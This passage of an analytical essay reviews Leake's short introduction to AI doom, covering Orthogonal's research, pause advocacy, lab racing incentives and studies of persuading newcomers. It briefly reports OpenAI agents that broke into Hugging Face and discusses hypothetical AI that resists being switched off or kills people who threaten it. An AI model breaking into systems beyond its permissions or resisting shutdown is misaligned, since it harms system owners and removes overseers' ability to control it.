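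Leake admits to never having done maths seriously before QACI, and to doing it only because almost nobody else would. In the announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". More than three years later, the public results are mainly definitions of goals. Leake mentions a second version of QACI and a newer proposal, ESP, which Leake thinks supersedes it, and says that both work only for one person or a small group. Leake has also removed some posts from public listings for fear that others would misuse them. Orthogonal may therefore have achieved more than it has shown, but outsiders can't check this, and outside checking is especially important for a plan that requires so much trust.

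### Is research the bottleneck?

Leake told newcomers in 2022 that they could help without doing research, but that research was the bottleneck. As evidence, the post cites the small size of the field, which Leake had heard estimated at anywhere from 70 to 300 people. The estimates probably vary so much because people disagree about what counts as alignment work. Even 300 is tiny for a problem this important. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing known alignment failures, so the amount of research no longer depends only on the number of researchers. But those agents worked on problems with clear tests, and there are still too few people working on the questions Leake considers central, such as what a good goal would be.

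The claim is also in tension with the warning about other developers. If a safe method isn't enough because others may not use it, work on getting them to use it could be just as scarce. Leake's answer in 2022 was the singleton, which would make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary. After founding Orthogonal, Leake still thought governance could gain a few years at most, and worried that warnings about AI would only impress governments and draw them into the race. But Leake also wrote that when other organizations try to buy time, Orthogonal intends to do the research "that this time is being bought for". On this view, a pause and research complement each other, because a pause is worth more if someone uses it to solve the problem.

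Leake later became more hopeful about slowing AI down. In a comment from 2023 or later, Leake wrote that donating to groups like PauseAI, a campaign founded in 2023 to halt development of the most powerful AI, does more good per dollar than investing in the chipmaker Nvidia. Leake said this holds even for selfish investors, since they also want to survive. Because the comment compares PauseAI with Nvidia and not with alignment research, it doesn't withdraw the claim about the bottleneck. In an undated comment, Leake hoped that convincing only the current heads of the major AI labs might gain most of the time that a broader effort could.

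Others went further. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a donor in the effective altruism movement thought it disturbingly likely that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligence arrives, and favoured advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI. PauseAI argues that a civic movement would make such regulation more likely to succeed and that hardly anyone is building one, though it makes this argument while asking for money. Leake's support for such groups conflicts with Leake's view that the world would have had more time if OpenAI had kept its chatbots to itself and the public had paid less attention to AI, because a mass movement needs public attention. The conflict matters less now that the public is already paying attention.

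Leake also believes the labs are acting against their own interests, because their staff would die with everyone else. Testimony by the AI researcher David Krueger to a Canadian parliamentary committee suggests why they might continue anyway. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said lab heads are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible.

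A small model shows how both things can be true. Suppose a lab values the outcome at 3 if it and its rival both pause, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival pausing. Pausing is worth 3q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so the lab does better to pause only if q is above one half. Two labs that would both like a joint pause will keep racing as long as each expects the other to race. Telling them more about the danger may not help much if they already accept it. Each needs a reason to expect the other to stop, such as a law or an agreement with inspections.

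By September 2026 the labs were asking for something of this kind. In a blog post quoted by Axios, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Leake had told outsiders something similar four years earlier, and OpenAI was one of the organizations Leake was worried about. OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least partly and for a while. But OpenAI's pause doesn't bind other labs, and those who want to slow the race still have to find a way to get every lab to slow down.

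## How the post works as an introduction, and how it was received

Leake wants people who have never heard of alignment to end up doing research on it, and the post introduces them to the subject in about a thousand words. Leake keeps it short by linking to other people's work wherever an explanation would run long. On when powerful AI might arrive, for example, the post refers readers to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and to the debate on LessWrong. Leake admits that "no small post" could deal with every counter-argument, and gives only the explanation that Leake finds intuitive.

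In about five minutes, a reader learns what Leake believes, how firmly, and what Leake would like people to do about it. Leake tells newcomers that some AI developers know the arguments and disagree, but never gives their reasons.

### Objections on a bingo card

For objections, Leake links to the "bad AI alignment take bingo", a joke bingo card that went round Twitter in March 2022, with squares such as "AI will never be smarter than humans". The original card had no answers, but another Twitter user soon wrote short replies to 24 of the objections. Leake presumably had this version in mind, since Leake promises responses as well.

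The replies work well against simple misunderstandings. For the square about turning the AI off if it turns against us, the reply is that humans can be switched off too, and that a developer who keeps switching an AI off gets no use out of it while other people build their own. Several other replies, including those on Asimov's laws of robotics and on penalizing an AI for killing people, amount to "we don't know how to do that". This is the first step of Leake's own argument, so a reader who doubts that step gets only a restatement of it. The card also predates the objections that most damage Leake's case, such as Belrose and Pope's attack on counting arguments and Gallow's work on random desires.

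The person who wrote the replies called them a conversation-starter and warned against treating them as authoritative. One forum reader added that claims like the orthogonality thesis are not obvious, and that a tweet-length answer is little evidence for them. Another reader disliked the claim that an AI would kill people for their atoms, which resembles Leake's third step, because most atoms are easier to get than those in people, who can run away or fight back. This reader thought an AI would more likely kill people because they threatened it, or by using up the things they need to live. The reader later conceded that an extremely fast AI might convert everything at once, but still worried that newcomers check one detail of a surprising argument and reject all of it if that detail looks wrong. Leake's wording is less open to this objection than the card's, because "everything we value"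 includes farmland and air as well as bodies.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists selected counterarguments directly under each argument. The first argument is close to Leake's, and the first counterargument is that AI may not tend to have bad goals at all. Readers can see immediately where the dispute lies, whereas in Leake's post they have to follow a link. Covering objections briefly is hard, though. *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, which discusses another short introduction, says the ideal essay would forestall objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice. Its writer managed this for a few common objections but found that doing it for all of them was "outside of my skill level".

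### The reading path

Leake's first piece of advice is to look after yourself, because people who despair probably create less value for themselves and the world. This is sensible in a post that has just told readers they will probably lose everything within twenty years. But the advice is only two sentences long, and a frightened reader might need more.

Leake next recommends a talk, without naming it or its speaker, and a post that summarizes the talk. The other recommendations are the chat server of Leake's organization; the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which is MIRI's advice to people who want to run their own small research group; and The Sequences, several hundred essays on rationality, mostly by Yudkowsky. Leake recommends The Sequences as a foundation for clear thinking, not as an explanation of AI risk.

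This path suits someone who already agrees with Leake and wants to join in. A reader who is interested but unconvinced gets less from it, since the *Field Guide* is written for people who want to do the research and The Sequences take months to read. The path also leads mostly to MIRI's school of thought, and Leake doesn't mention others. By contrast, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes an argument by Ege Erdil that powerful AI is decades away and a discussion between two experts who disagree about the pace of progress.

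### Comments and reading lists

There is little record of how the post was received. On the EA Forum, one reader of *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment* asked why people were downvoting it. The reader liked it for being straightforward, and would have been more likely to skim the same points in professional language. Another comment described the missing capital letters as "a costly, credible signal" that Leake wasn't writing to impress employers or academics. A further comment reads, in full, "easily best intro to agi safety".

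No commenter explains the downvotes. The praise comes from people who already read a forum where AI risk is a standard topic, but Leake wrote the post for people outside the field. The point about capital letters is weaker than it sounds, because Leake often writes in lower case and because sincere people can be wrong.

AISafety.info, a website of introductory material on AI risk, includes the post among 24 "quick reads" of under about ten minutes. It isn't one of the site's six top recommendations, but those weren't chosen for being quick. The shortest, Nate Soares's *Four Background Claims*, takes ten minutes, and the longest takes about six hours. Yudkowsky's far better-known *AGI Ruin* isn't among the six either.

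A forum user's December 2022 list of overviews does not include Leake's post, but the post was then only about a month old and the user was still asking for suggestions. The 80,000 Hours list does not include it either, but nine of the eleven readings there date from 2024 or later. Neither omission is much evidence that anyone read the post and thought it poor. Nobody appears to have measured whether the post changed readers' minds.

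More is known about how people reacted to a much longer introduction, Michael Tontchev's *A gentle introduction to why AI might end the human race* (2023). Tontchev spent two months on it and first shared it with his colleagues at Meta. He reported over 300 reactions there, and some readers told him the article had convinced them to switch to working on alignment. One wrote that life now had "two states of being: before reading your doc and after". There is no comparable testimony for Leake's post. But Tontchev doesn't say how many people changed careers, and colleagues who found the article unconvincing had less reason to write to him.

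Leake's introduction also requires more trust from the reader than Tontchev's. Tontchev starts with the benefits of technology and then shows at length what GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could do. For example, it outscored 90 percent of people on the bar exam for lawyers, while its predecessor outscored 10 percent. He argues that AI will reach human level only after presenting this evidence. Leake asserts that powerful AI is coming soon and provides links. Tontchev's approach is better for a reader who doubts that AI will amount to much, although his examples were badly out of date by 2026, and Leake's post has few examples that could go out of date.

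People still wanted good short introductions more than three years after Leake wrote one. Katja Grace (2026), who works at AI Impacts and helped write its list of ten arguments, wrote in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* that she had "really wanted more good short accounts" of the danger, and kept putting off writing her own. She was recommending a podcast based on her own case for AI risk, not assessing Leake's post. AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request* announced two new introductions for busy laypeople, which the site's team wanted to be frank, concise and non-combative. Leake's post is all three, but its unexplained terms make it harder for the general public to follow.

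### What persuades newcomers

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) reports the most useful experiment on introductions like these. The blogger Scott Alexander assigned about three thousand people to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. All four AI essays did better than the placebo, with no significant differences among them.

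Lyle Cantor's essay, one of the four, was by Cantor's account only about a fifth as long as the others, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing a short introduction. It lost more of its effect over the month than the others did, but Alexander attributed this to noise.

Readers complained about the academic style of Cantor's piece, a fault Leake's post doesn't have. One reader stopped reading when Cantor told her she must be thinking that a clever AI would realize paperclips were stupid, because she wasn't thinking that. Cantor answered that he had expected most readers to think so, and that the orthogonality thesis, which Leake covers in half a sentence, was the major obstacle to persuading people.

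Alexander also asked about separate parts of the argument. Before reading, people rated the likelihood that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 6.8 out of 10 on average, but the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year at only 4.8, the lowest of the five claims. The post leaves out this jump, although Leake's singleton scenario depends on it.

The participants weren't typical newcomers, since only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate and many were fans of Alexander's writing. Roughly a third didn't return for the follow-up, and some participants may have raised their answers out of politeness to Alexander.

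Much shorter material can also produce a response, at least at first. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, about the time it takes to read most of Leake's post. Afterwards 79 percent reported more concern, 21 percent of them "much more". But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the questioner wants, and feeling more concerned takes far less commitment than changing careers.

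Adding counterarguments can undo an argument's persuasive effect. AI Impacts tested its arguments on the American public in an informal survey with four versions, which Grace described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percent. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so such small changes deserve little weight. A reader of AI Impacts proposed following each counterargument with a response, to offset the effect of merely seeing an objection. The annotated bingo card has this format. By linking to the card instead of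 including it in the post, Leake may have made the post more persuasive but left readers less well informed.

People who know the subject well react differently from newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. These people had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the figures are a poor guide to how a random stranger would react.

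Machine learning researchers are an even harder audience, and they matter to Leake because many of them already have the skills for alignment research. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 of them to rate eight introductions. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field. Several disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence. Leake's post is philosophical, opens with extinction and contains no experiments, so they would probably have rated it poorly. But one commenter noted that the pieces they preferred were also less direct about extinction. A researcher could enjoy one of those pieces and then work on something that does little to prevent extinction.

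Opening with extinction also looks like a mistake if the aim is to win over the public. In *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on AI messages. The sequence that worked for both conservatives and liberals started with present harms such as lost jobs, then described the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe.

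Leake needed researchers more than voters, and someone who worries mainly about losing a job has no particular reason to study agent foundations. Leake later worried that public attention to AI would lead more people to build it, and so might not have welcomed a large audience. An introduction to AI doom carries the same risk, because it has to convince readers that AI will be extraordinarily powerful before it can convince them that AI is dangerous. The experiments measured how worried people became, how much they liked a text or what policies they supported, but none tracked whether anyone went on to build AI.
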